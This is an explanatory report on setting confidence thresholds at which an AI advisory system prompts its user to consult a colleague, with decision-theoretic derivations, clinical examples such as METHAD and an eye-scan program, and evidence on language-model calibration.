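# Confidence thresholds that prompt users of AI advice to consult other people

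## What is a threshold that refers a user to other people?

An AI advisory system recommends an action or scores a case, and a person, the user, makes the decision. A referral threshold is a preset value of the system's output at which the advice comes with a prompt to consult a peer, another qualified person, about the case before deciding. Referral means either giving the user this prompt or sending the case to a peer before the decision. A full design has a lower and an upper threshold, and the range of outputs between them is the referral zone.

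Professionals in many fields routinely ask a colleague when in doubt. The skin-cancer clinicians in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* compared this with checking an AI tool on a hard case, though they disagreed on whether the tool was like an expert, a peer or a less expert colleague. In their accounts, clinicians seek a second opinion when they feel unsure. A threshold instead prompts the user to consult someone based on the system's output, which matters most when the user feels sure but the output is borderline.

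Researchers call the underlying arrangement a judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes it as one in which a human judge gets help from an AI adviser but still makes the decision. Referral adds a second, human adviser in some cases.

### Two kinds of output

Which outputs count as borderline depends on what the number measures. Some systems produce a score for or against an action. Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, studied a program that reads retinal scans of patients with neovascular macular degeneration, a disease that doctors treat with injections into the eye. The program gives a disease activity score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more means "inject" and anything lower means "watch and wait". Scores near either end, such as 3 or 97, are clear,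 and the doubtful cases lie around the middle. Marking off that middle range takes two thresholds, and Rothaus and colleagues tried 33 and 64.

Other systems attach a confidence score to an answer, which *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines as the estimated probability that the specific answer is correct. A lower score means more doubt. The system gives advice without a prompt to consult other people when the score is above the upper threshold, adds the prompt when the score is between the two thresholds, and gives no advice when the score is below the lower one. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on AI answers to questions about medical images, describes an adviser with only the lower threshold, which withholds any recommendation with a confidence below 6 on a scale from 1 to 10.

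| Output | Score for or against an action | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | Advice against the action, no prompt | No advice |
| Between the thresholds | Advice with a prompt to consult | Advice with a prompt to consult |
| Above the upper threshold | Advice in favour of the action, no prompt | Advice, no prompt |

On a yes-or-no question, a designer can convert between a referral zone and a confidence threshold if the score is a true probability *p* that the action is right. Confidence in the favoured option is then the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so a referral zone from 0.35 to 0.65 on *p* covers the same cases as a confidence of 0.65 or less. This confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so a threshold for withholding advice has to be above 0.5.

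The literature sometimes blurs these two kinds of score. *Thyroid nodule and lymph node metastasis assessment from ultrasound images* describes a program that flags cases "falling below a predetermined threshold" and gives scores between 0.4 and 0.6 as an example. The wording fits a confidence score, but the numbers fit a score for or against a diagnosis. The flag can come with a suggestion to take more images, which prompts the user to gather data rather than consult anyone. A pair of numbers around 0.5 does not always mark a referral zone. Cohen, Nissanholtz-Gannot and Adler (2026), in *The AI inversion model*, use 0.45 and 0.55 as placeholder values, but their human review starts above 0.55.

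### METHAD, with a referral zone added

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe METHAD, a prototype adviser on clinical ethics, in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. It advises on whether doctors should go ahead with a medical intervention, such as chemotherapy for a ten-year-old whose parents want it stopped because of the side effects. The user enters twenty facts, including the likely gain in length and quality of life, the risks, and the patient's wishes and capacity to decide. A network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections combines these facts under three principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. At each step, every node adds up the weighted values it receives and maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Once the values settle, an output node gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the intervention)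 to 1 (strongly in favour).

Meier and colleagues took 69 cases from published collections. Each had a recommended answer, either from the source or from their ethicists' view of what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. They counted a METHAD output of 0.5 or more as approval. By that rule, METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92% of its training cases and 75% of the test cases.

Meier and colleagues give two examples to show that the single cutoff hides how far an output is from its label. An output of 0.45 counts as an error when the label is 0.6, although the two are close, while an output of 0.55 counts as correct when the label is 1.0, although they are far apart. METHAD shows its user the number, which they argue flags borderline cases that may need greater scrutiny, but they set no thresholds for referral.

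Suppose a hospital added a pair of thresholds, at 0.35 and 0.65. These values and the outputs in this example are hypothetical. If METHAD returns 0.15 for a case, which is below the lower threshold, the doctor sees a recommendation against the intervention and no prompt. If it returns 0.55, which is between the thresholds, the doctor sees that the output slightly favours the intervention, with a suggestion to talk to a colleague before deciding. The plain cut alone would have made this an ordinary approval. If it returns 0.70, the doctor sees a recommendation in favour and no prompt.

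The output of 0.70 should concern the hospital, because METHAD's outputs on test cases differed from the labels by 0.23 on average, and the zone extends only 0.15 to either side of 0.5. An average error is enough to move a case that the ethicists would rate 0.47, slightly on the side of refusal, to 0.70 and out of the zone. Widening the zone would catch more such cases but require more consultations. It is unclear whether METHAD's errors are concentrated near 0.5, because Meier and colleagues reported their results by type of case and not by output.

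Meier and colleagues did find one systematic error. When competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, METHAD's outputs were at first 0.3 to 0.6 above the labels. If the label was 0, most of the outputs would have fallen inside the hypothetical zone and prompted the user to consult a colleague, who might well have spotted the problem. If the label was 0.2, some outputs could have been as high as 0.8 and produced no prompt. A threshold could not have reduced the error itself, which Meier and colleagues did by adding training cases in which autonomy is the deciding factor.

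An output in the middle of the scale is also ambiguous. Because the labels are graded, 0.5 can be an accurate description of a case on which ethicists are torn or a bad estimate of a case they would find easy. A colleague helps by weighing the values afresh in the first situation and by correcting a mistake in the second, but users cannot tell from the number alone which situation they are in.

### Errors, calibration and reliance

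A false positive is a recommendation to act where the right answer was to hold off, and a false negative is the reverse. Rothaus and colleagues compared the eye program's recommendations with specialists' decisions at 429 examinations and counted 33 false positives and 39 false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing action in which the program recommends it (115 of 154, or 75%). Specificity is the share of the remaining cases in which the program recommends holding off (242 of 275, or 88%). The two errors are seldom equally harmful, so a referral zone need not extend equally far on both sides of the cut.

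A zone is useful if the program errs more often inside it than outside. In their study, senior specialists re-examined the cases on which the program and the clinic had disagreed, plus 25 on which they had agreed, and corrected some of the clinic's decisions. Against that corrected record, the program made 47 errors in 412 eligible examinations, using a cutoff tuned to the data. The zone from 33 to 64 held 89 examinations and, by subtraction, 22 of the errors. The program was therefore wrong on about 25% of cases inside the zone and 8% outside. However, 25 errors still lay outside the zone, and 20 of those were missed injections. The analysis was retrospective and used a single centre's records, and no doctor changed a decision because of it.

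Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. Perfect calibration requires that, for every value *t* from 0 to 1,

P(answer correct | confidence = *t*) = *t*,

so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A common summary is the expected calibration error: sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with larger bins counting for more.

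Language models' stated confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy tests, but on the hardest of a set of questions about life expectancy they stated 34% confidence when the true probability was about 10%. Such overconfidence could prevent a referral on hard questions, where users would need one most.

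A threshold needs confidence scores that differ between right and wrong answers, in addition to good calibration. A system that states 75% confidence on every case and is right on 75% of them is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A prompt to consult is mainly a remedy for over-reliance, but it can cause under-reliance if users read it as a sign that the advice is wrong. In the eye data, 67 of the 89 recommendations inside the zone were right.

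### How referral differs from deferral and other designs

In deferral, the system withholds its answer and leaves the case to a human. Rothaus and colleagues tested a deferral rule under which the program issued a recommendation outside the zone, but a human would have to decide without one inside it. In referral, the user still sees the advice and is free to act on it, and another person may join the decision. Deferral keeps weak advice from swaying the user, whereas referral preserves any information in that advice but takes a colleague's time and relies on that colleague to limit the harm.

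Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, sort medical cases into three pathways: AI alone, clinician alone, and clinician with AI advice. The clinician-alone pathway is deferral. Referral would be a branch of the third pathway, for cases in which one clinician with AI advice may not be enough. Jia and colleagues write that the AI "refers" a case when it makes no prediction, and they discuss an earlier "decision-referral" design for radiology that passes cases to the ordinary workflow without showing the AI's prediction, but this report calls both of these deferral.

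In the AI-alone pathway, the system handles easy cases automatically, such as scans it classes as normal with high confidence, and no person takes part in the decision. Referral leaves every decision with the user and brings in other people when the system's confidence is low. Jia and colleagues object to routing by confidence alone because some decisions are grave enough to need a human even when the system is confident. The same objection applies to a referral zone, because a high confidence score is a poor reason not to consult a colleague if a mistake would be disastrous.

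A second opinion on every case needs no threshold. It would also reach the confident errors, such as the 25 outside the zone in the eye data, but it would take 412 consultations there instead of 89. (Calling in a colleague because the user and the system disagree is a separate trigger, which can fire at any output.)

Who the user is referred to also matters. *CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026), a conceptual framework without data, separates deferring to human judgment from escalating a conflict to a clinical supervisor. Escalation resembles referral because it can involve someone besides the user, but its trigger is a conflict between the AI's advice and a hospital protocol, and a supervisor has authority that a peer lacks. The paper also proposes setting the safety threshold for deferral by role, so that a resident reaches it sooner than a specialist. A referral threshold could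 also vary by role.

### What a threshold has to get right

A referral threshold improves decisions only if it picks cases where help is needed, the user then consults a peer, and the peer adds something that neither the user nor the system had. A weakness in any of these limits the benefit. To illustrate with the eye data, suppose that users would otherwise follow the program, that they consult a peer on half of the 89 prompted cases, and that the peer corrects half of the errors in the cases discussed. The threshold would then remove five or six of the 47 errors. If the peer also talked the user out of correct advice one time in ten, it would add about three new errors.

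Researchers can use existing records to test how well a threshold picks cases, as the eye study did. Testing what users do next requires an experiment, ideally with professionals, since 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. How the help arrives may also matter. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two user studies that found signs that people follow a machine's prediction less when it appears automatically than when they have asked for it. Users might also resist a colleague's opinion that they sought only because of a prompt, though the studies did not test that.

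Giacchetta and colleagues prove a general result about extra information that a decision-maker can have on only a limited share of cases. The best rule is to provide it where it most reduces the expected loss from the decision, and never where it would increase that loss. If the extra information is a peer's opinion, the ideal threshold applies to the expected benefit of asking. The system's uncertainty is at best a proxy for that benefit. It is a poor guide when the peer would find the case just as hard, or when the user would have decided correctly alone.

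## Where should the lower and upper thresholds lie in theory?

In theory, a system should prompt a consultation whenever the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the burden of consulting. Setting the two thresholds requires a probability, values for the harms and burdens involved, and an estimate of how good the peer is. The method comes from work on two older problems, one in machine reading and one in medicine.

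### Chow's rule and the test thresholds

In the 1950s C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation studied machines that read printed numerals on cheques. When a character was smudged, the machine could guess or reject it. Chow's 1957 paper assigned each outcome a penalty, highest for a misreading and lowest for a correct reading, and derived the rule with the lowest expected penalty. In Chow's 1970 version, the machine rejects a character if the probability of the most likely reading is below 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for a rejection on a scale from 0 for a correct reading to 1 for an error. If *c* is 0.1, the machine rejects every character whose most likely reading has a probability below 90%. If only two readings are possible, it never rejects when *c* is above 0.5. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) contains both papers.

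Chow's rule is a deferral rule, because rejected characters were rescanned or inspected manually. It assigns the same penalty to every rejection and does not account for how often the human inspector is right.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers when to seek help that can be wrong, in this case from a diagnostic test that also carries risks. A doctor can withhold treatment, treat at once, or test first, and the paper derives two probabilities of disease that separate these options. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold and treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the doctor should run the test and base the decision on the result.

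A consultation can serve as the test. It also takes time, effort or money and can mislead, so it is worth having only if it might change the decision.

### Deriving the two thresholds

Let *p* be the probability that the action is right, *M* the cost of a miss (a false negative), *F* the cost of a false positive, and *k* the cost of consulting. The peer, like the eye program, has a sensitivity *s* (for cases that need action) and a specificity *t* (for the rest). Assume for now that the user does whatever the peer recommends. The expected losses are then:

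- not acting: *pM*
- acting: (1 − *p*)*F*
- consulting: *k* + *p*(1 − *s*)*M* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)*F*

Without a peer to consult, the user should act when *p* is above the single cut, *F*/(*F* + *M*), because acting then has the smaller loss. METHAD and the eye program both cut their scores at the middle of the scale, which is best only if the scores are probabilities and the two errors have equal losses.

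At the lower threshold, not acting and consulting have equal losses:

*pM* = *k* + *p*(1 − *s*)*M* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)*F*

Moving the terms with *p* to the left gives *p*(*sM* + (1 − *t*)*F*) = *k* + (1 − *t*)*F*, and so

lower threshold = (*k* + (1 − *t*)*F*) / (*sM* + (1 − *t*)*F*).

At the upper threshold, acting and consulting have equal losses, and the same steps give

upper threshold = (*tF* − *k*) / (*tF* + (1 − *s*)*M*).

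*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the same formulas for diagnostic tests, with *M* as the benefit of treating a sick patient and *F* as the harm of treating a healthy one.

### A worked example

Suppose a miss carries a loss of 10, a false positive a loss of 5 and a consultation a loss of 0.5, and the peer is right 90% of the time on both positive and negative cases. Without the option to consult, the single threshold is 5/15, or about 0.33. With it, the lower threshold is 1/9.5, about 0.11, and the upper threshold is 4/5.5, about 0.73.

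| Probability that action is right | Loss from not acting | Loss from acting | Loss from consulting | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 4.50 | 1.05 | Do not act |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.10 | Consult |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.25 | Consult |
| 0.80 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 | Act |

If the consultation costs 2 instead of 0.5, the zone shrinks to between 0.26 and 0.45. If the cost stays at 0.5 but the peer is right only 70% of the time, the zone runs from 0.24 to 0.46. Lowering the peer's accuracy by 20 percentage points therefore narrows the zone about as much as quadrupling the cost.

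Consulting is most valuable at the single cut, where it lowers the expected cost of errors by (*s* + *t* − 1) × *FM*/(*F* + *M*). In the example, that is 0.8 × 3.33, or about 2.67. If a consultation costs more than this, the zone vanishes and the user should never consult. With the 70% peer, the limit is 1.33. For a peer who guesses, *s* + *t* equals 1, so the limit is zero.

Even with *k* at zero, the zone for the 90% peer runs only from 0.05 to 0.82. Outside that range, the system's output is stronger evidence than the peer's answer, so a user who followed the peer would do worse on average.

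The formulas simplify when the two errors cost the same and the peer is equally good at both kinds of case. The lower threshold is then the peer's error rate plus *c*, the cost of a consultation as a fraction of the cost of an error, and the upper threshold is 1 minus that sum. The hypothetical METHAD zone from 0.35 to 0.65 would suit a peer who errs on 25% of cases and whose time costs a tenth as much as an error. Chow's rule is the special case in which the peer never errs, and its thresholds are *c* and 1 − *c*.

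### Why the zone is lopsided

In the worked example, the zone extends 0.23 below the single cut and 0.39 above it. Below the cut, a user who doesn't consult anyone would not act, which risks a miss. Because a miss carries a loss of 10, the expected loss from not acting falls by 0.10 each time *p* drops by 0.01, so there is soon little loss for a consultation to prevent. Above the cut, a user who doesn't consult anyone would act, which risks a false positive and a loss of 5. The expected loss from acting falls by only 0.05 each time *p* rises by 0.01, so consulting stays worthwhile over a wider range.

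The zone is shorter on the side of the more harmful error, a miss, partly because the harm of misses has already lowered the cut from 0.5 to 0.33, and the lower threshold with it. The asymmetry also comes partly from measuring in probabilities. If consulting a peer takes no time or effort and the peer is right 90% of the time, the two thresholds lie at one ninth and nine times the odds of the cut, so they are equally far from it on a log-odds scale.

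The zone between the two thresholds can be lopsided, as a medical case shows. *Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) considers a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. Treatment lowers the risk of death by 8 percentage points if there is a clot and raises it by 1 point if there is none, so without a test, treatment is better when the probability of a clot is above 1/9, or 11.1%. A near-perfect X-ray test for clots kills 0.2% of patients, so testing gives the lowest risk of death between a lower threshold of 2.5% and an upper threshold of 80%. A designer who set equal margins around 11.1% would put the upper threshold far too low.

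Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, apply the same comparison of costs to a classifier and a human reviewer. The classifier predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. Their main scenario assigns a cost of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the reviewer never errs, a day classified as safe should go to review when its chance of being warm exceeds 1%, and a day classified as warm should go to review when the chance of a false alarm exceeds 33%. In terms of *p*, the zone runs from 0.01 to 0.67.

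That upper threshold depends heavily on the reviewer being perfect. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the formulas above put the zone between 0.014 and 0.13, if the system raises the alarm whenever that has a lower expected loss than staying silent. At a probability of 0.3, for example, asking the reviewer would risk a wrong all-clear, with a loss of 100, to avoid a false alarm, with a loss of 3. When misses are very harmful, a fallible peer is useful mainly for cases that would otherwise end in no action.

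### Where the costs come from

The formulas need values for *F*, *M* and *k*, and people disagree about them. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of the probability of tuberculosis at which doctors should start treatment. Calculations from expected benefits and harms put this single threshold at about 2–3%, but most clinicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation the paper offers is that clinicians count a death caused by treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease.

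A cutoff of 2.5% implies that a miss is 39 times as bad as a false positive, and a cutoff of 50% implies that they are equally bad. If a peer is free to consult and right 90% of the time, the referral zone would run from 0.3% to 19% for the 2.5% cutoff and from 10% to 90% for the 50% cutoff. These zones overlap only between 10% and 19%, so a hospital has to decide whose weighting of misses against false positives to use before it calculates the thresholds.

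The harm from an error also differs between cases. One study in the review asked clinicians about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, and calculated when a particular test would be useful. For a stable inpatient, the test was worth running at probabilities between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable inpatient, where a missed diagnosis is more dangerous, the range was 0.08% to 23%. A single pair of thresholds would therefore be wrong for at least one of these patients. The harm can also change with the probability itself, and *The threshold model revisited* (2018) includes this variant. For instance, if strong scores tend to come from advanced disease, *M* rises with *p* and the simple formulas no longer hold.

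A consultation requires more than the peer's time. Winkler, Gerlach and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*, interviewed nine German general practitioners about 26 patients and found eleven factors that shifted their threshold for referring a patient to a specialist. One doctor had the cardiologists' personal phone numbers, while another had to go through practice staff, and the patients had to find someone to drive them. Trust mattered too, because some doctors thought certain specialists performed invasive procedures too readily. In the formulas, distance and delay raise *k*, while a specialist who overtreats has a low *t*. Both narrow the zone, so two hospitals with the same AI may need different thresholds.

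Peers may also lack the time for every worthwhile consultation. Yu and colleagues prove that the best policy is then to pick the cases with the largest expected saving. In the worked example, a hospital could do this by raising *k* until the number of prompts fits the time available. The zone for *k* = 2 contains exactly the cases in which a consultation at *k* = 0.5 would save more than 1.5. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 2 would lower the upper threshold from 0.73 to 0.45 but raise the lower one only from 0.11 to 0.26.

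### If the probabilities are wrong

The derivation treats *p* as a calibrated probability. Suppose the system in the worked example outputs 0.05 for cases in which action is right 15% of the time. The output is below the lower threshold, so the user sees no prompt and does not act, with an expected loss of 1.50. A consultation would have reduced the expected loss to 1.08. Overconfidence of this kind pushes outputs out of the zone at both ends.

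*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies Chow's rule to a system that writes database queries to answer clinical questions and withholds answers that are too likely to be wrong. If a wrong answer does λ times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should deliver an answer only when the probability of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ). The rule is optimal only if the estimated probabilities match how often the answers are right, so the designers calibrate their estimates before applying it.

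The alternative is to move the thresholds and leave the outputs unchanged. If action turns out to be right in 11% of the cases with an output of 0.05, the lower threshold should be set at 0.05. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A referral zone has two thresholds, so a designer can correct one without changing the other. Both remedies require data on how often action is right at each output.

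METHAD needs such a step even if it makes no errors, because an output of 0.7 does not mean that ethicists would approve the intervention 70% of the time. The formulas cannot determine METHAD's thresholds until someone has measured how often ethicists approve at each output.

### If the peer struggles with the same cases

The formulas use one sensitivity and one specificity for all cases, but a case that is hard for the system may also be hard for the peer. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied this problem with a second AI model as the peer. The best rule is to pass a case on when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty for asking. They prove that a threshold on the first model's confidence does just as well if the second model has the same chance of being right on every case.

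The threshold can fail if the second judge is a specialist who is excellent on some cases and poor on others, because it also sends the specialist uncertain cases outside the specialty. It can also fail if some cases have unreliable labels, because neither judge can do better than chance on them. Clinical ethics cases on which experts are evenly split may have this problem.

In the worked example, suppose the peer is right 90% of the time on most cases but only 55% of the time on those near the single cut. At a probability of 0.33, consulting has an expected loss of 3.50, compared with 3.33 for either acting or not acting. Consulting is still the best option at 0.20 and at 0.60. The ideal referral zone therefore has a gap in the middle, which two thresholds cannot describe.

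There is a simple check when the errors are equally serious. Yu and colleagues prove that when the reviewer's decision replaces the system's, review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on the cases sent to review. On one set of cases in their river data, the reviewer had to be right more than 93% of the time. The eye program was right on 75% of the cases in its zone, so a peer whose opinion settled those cases would have to be right on more than 75% of them, and the peer's overall accuracy could be a misleading guide to that.

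A more ambitious approach is to estimate the peer's accuracy case by case. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), describe a method that trains one model to answer and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then defers to the expert when the second model is more confident than the first. They point out that an expert may have information the system lacks, such as something seen while examining a patient. They object that a model trained without regard to the expert uses capacity on cases the expert could handle, when it could specialise in the rest.

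The derivation also assumes that the peer's sensitivity is the same whatever the system's output. But if a scan is misleading to both of them, the peer will do worst on the cases that the system has scored wrongly. Suppose the peer recognises 90% of all cases that need action, but only half of those to which the system gave a low score. At an output of 0.20, the saving from a consultation falls from 0.90 to 0.10, and the lower threshold rises from 0.11 to 0.18. Peers who see the AI's advice before giving their own opinion may be especially likely to repeat its errors.

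Böttcher and Felder assume that different tests err independently given the patient's true condition. They call this assumption common in the medical literature but note that real results may be correlated. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) derives a deferral rule that avoids this assumption by using the expert's actual probability of being right on the case at hand, which may change over time. The designer of a referral zone can also avoid it by measuring *s* and *t* separately at each level of output, though this takes many more records of peers' answers than measuring each only once overall.

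### If the user does not follow the peer

Inside the zone, a user who weighs the evidence correctly will follow a peer who gives a plain yes or no. As de Rooij and colleagues explain for diagnostic tests, a result matters only if it can move the probability across the single cut. In the worked example, the cut is at 0.33. At an output of 0.20, a yes from the peer raises the probability to 0.69 and a no lowers it to 0.03, so the peer's answer determines whether the user should act. At an output of 0.90, a no lowers the probability only to 0.50, which is still above the cut, so the user should act anyway.

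Users sometimes ask for a peer's opinion and then ignore it. If they follow the peer only a fraction *f* of the time, at random, and otherwise do what they would have done alone, consulting delivers only that fraction of its benefit, while its burden *k* stays the same. The thresholds are then the same as if the burden were *k*/*f*. For example, if users follow the peer one time in four, a burden of 0.5 has the same effect as a burden of 2, which shrinks the zone to between 0.26 and 0.45. With the same burden of 0.5, consulting is never worth it if users follow the peer less than about 19% of the time.

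Peers also seldom give a bare yes or no. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that treating a graded test result as binary, with a fixed sensitivity and specificity, leads to too little testing. Treating a peer's graded advice as binary should likewise lead to too little consulting. Suppose the peer in the worked example gives a firm yes in 60% of the cases that need action and in 1% of those that don't. At an output of 0.10, a user who consults the peer and acts only on a firm yes has an expected loss of 0.95, compared with 1.00 for not acting and 1.05 for consulting and following every yes. The lower threshold drops from 0.11 to 0.09, so the simple formulas make the zone slightly too narrow for a user who can take the peer's confidence into account.

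Users can also ignore the prompt. In *A system dynamics model of clinical decision thresholds*, Sheldrick, Breuer and colleagues (2016) list ten trials of screening questionnaires for developmental and behavioural disorders. Doctors in these trials referred between 10% and 86% of the children who screened positive. They argue that a screening score can improve a doctor's assessment without changing how much evidence the doctor wants before referring.

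When users ignore a prompt at random, they avoid the cost of the consultation but also lose its benefit, so this does not change where the thresholds should lie. Users may also have good reason to ignore a prompt. The *p* in the formulas should reflect everything known before the consultation, and a doctor who has examined the patient may know that a case is clear even though the system, working from a scan alone, gives it an output of 0.5.

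## Which signal should the thresholds be applied to?

The thresholds so far apply to the system's own estimate of how likely an action or answer is to be right. Unless the zone covers every case, a system using them never refers the errors it makes with high confidence. Other signals might help identify some of those errors.

### Confident errors

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 cases through an advisory system. Of these, 600 fall outside the referral zone, where the system is right 95% of the time, and 400 fall inside it, where the system is right 70% of the time. The zone contains 120 of the 150 errors. The other 30 reach the user as confident advice with no prompt to consult anyone. If users follow unprompted advice, accuracy cannot rise above 97%, even if they consult peers on all 400 prompted cases and those peers never err.

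Better calibration would not remove these errors, because a perfectly calibrated system that states 95% confidence in 600 answers is wrong on 30 of them. A wider zone would catch some, but the added consultations would include only one error in every 20, if the errors are evenly spread, compared with one in every 3.3 inside the current zone. The eye program described earlier did worse than this example, with 25 of its 47 errors outside the zone.

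Users are also less likely to catch a confident error themselves. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points where the confidence suited the advice (high when right, low when wrong) and by only 2 points where it did not. The researchers also measured how often people who were right at first gave in to wrong advice, using an index on which 1 means they accepted it as often as they rejected it. The index was 0.46 when the wrong advice had high confidence and 0.14 when it had low confidence.

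This result is better evidence for the value of confidence that differs between right and wrong answers than for the value of calibration. Fregosi and colleagues describe it as an effect of calibration, but even perfectly calibrated advice can include a few confident errors.

### How well confidence separates right from wrong answers

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this property metacognitive sensitivity and measure it with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

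In their model, the log-odds of the confidence scores follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ for right answers and another with mean μ₀ for wrong ones, both with standard deviation σ. The distance between the curves is *d* = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ, and

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The model makes it possible to calculate what a given AUC is worth to a hospital that can afford 400 consultations per 1,000 cases. For a system that is right 85% of the time, referring the 400 least confident answers gives:

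| AUC | Errors with a prompt | Errors without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.70 | 97 | 53 |
| 0.82 | 120 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 136 | 14 |

The third row matches the example above. Maintaining a threshold often involves recalibration, which normally changes the scores without changing their order. The AUC therefore stays the same, and the same 400 cases remain the least confident. Li and Steyvers note that raising the AUC typically requires changing the model's architecture or training. Buyers should also check which AUC a vendor reports, because the usual figure for a medical AI measures how well its scores separate sick patients from healthy ones.

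A less accurate AI can be the better adviser if its confidence is more informative. Li and Steyvers showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise. Each worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 rounds and learned the right answer after every round. They were right about 55% of the time on their own.

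| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | Users' accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

The AI that was right 55% of the time led to significantly better decisions than the first three, which were more accurate. This is because users could be right about 80% of the time if the AI's confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. They would follow it on the 55% of rounds it got right and rely on themselves for the rest, where they would be right 55% of the time.

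This advantage depends on having a good alternative to the AI. Li and Steyvers show that if the user can only guess, the more accurate AI is always better. A peer would be another alternative. Li and Steyvers suggest consulting another human or AI when the first AI is unsure, but their experiment didn't include that option.

### The stated confidence of language models

The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask it for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without special access to the facts. It scored the models by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875, and five of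 the 15 models did worse.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. (Newer models have since overtaken all of those tested.) Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence, and it was right more often when its confidence was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and nearly all its confidence ratings were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. With such a model, a referral zone from 40% to 75% would hardly ever prompt users to consult someone else, however often the model was wrong.

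Another problem is that a model's confidence may barely change as questions get harder. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew with the difficulty of life-expectancy questions. A slope of 1 means roughly that confidence stayed the same while accuracy fell. The average slope was 0.17 for models that reason before answering and 0.73 for ordinary chat models, and it was almost exactly 1 for one chat model, Claude Haiku 3. The chat models also gave round numbers 91% of the time. With so many answers at the same few values, a small change in a threshold can add or remove many prompts.

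Stated confidence is even less reliable in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. On questions where stated confidence was almost useless, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity reached an AUC of 0.6 to 0.8. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Models encode well-calibrated information about their accuracy along one direction of their internal activity, but encode their stated confidence along a nearly unrelated one. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate greatly reduced calibration error. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which companies often don't give their customers.

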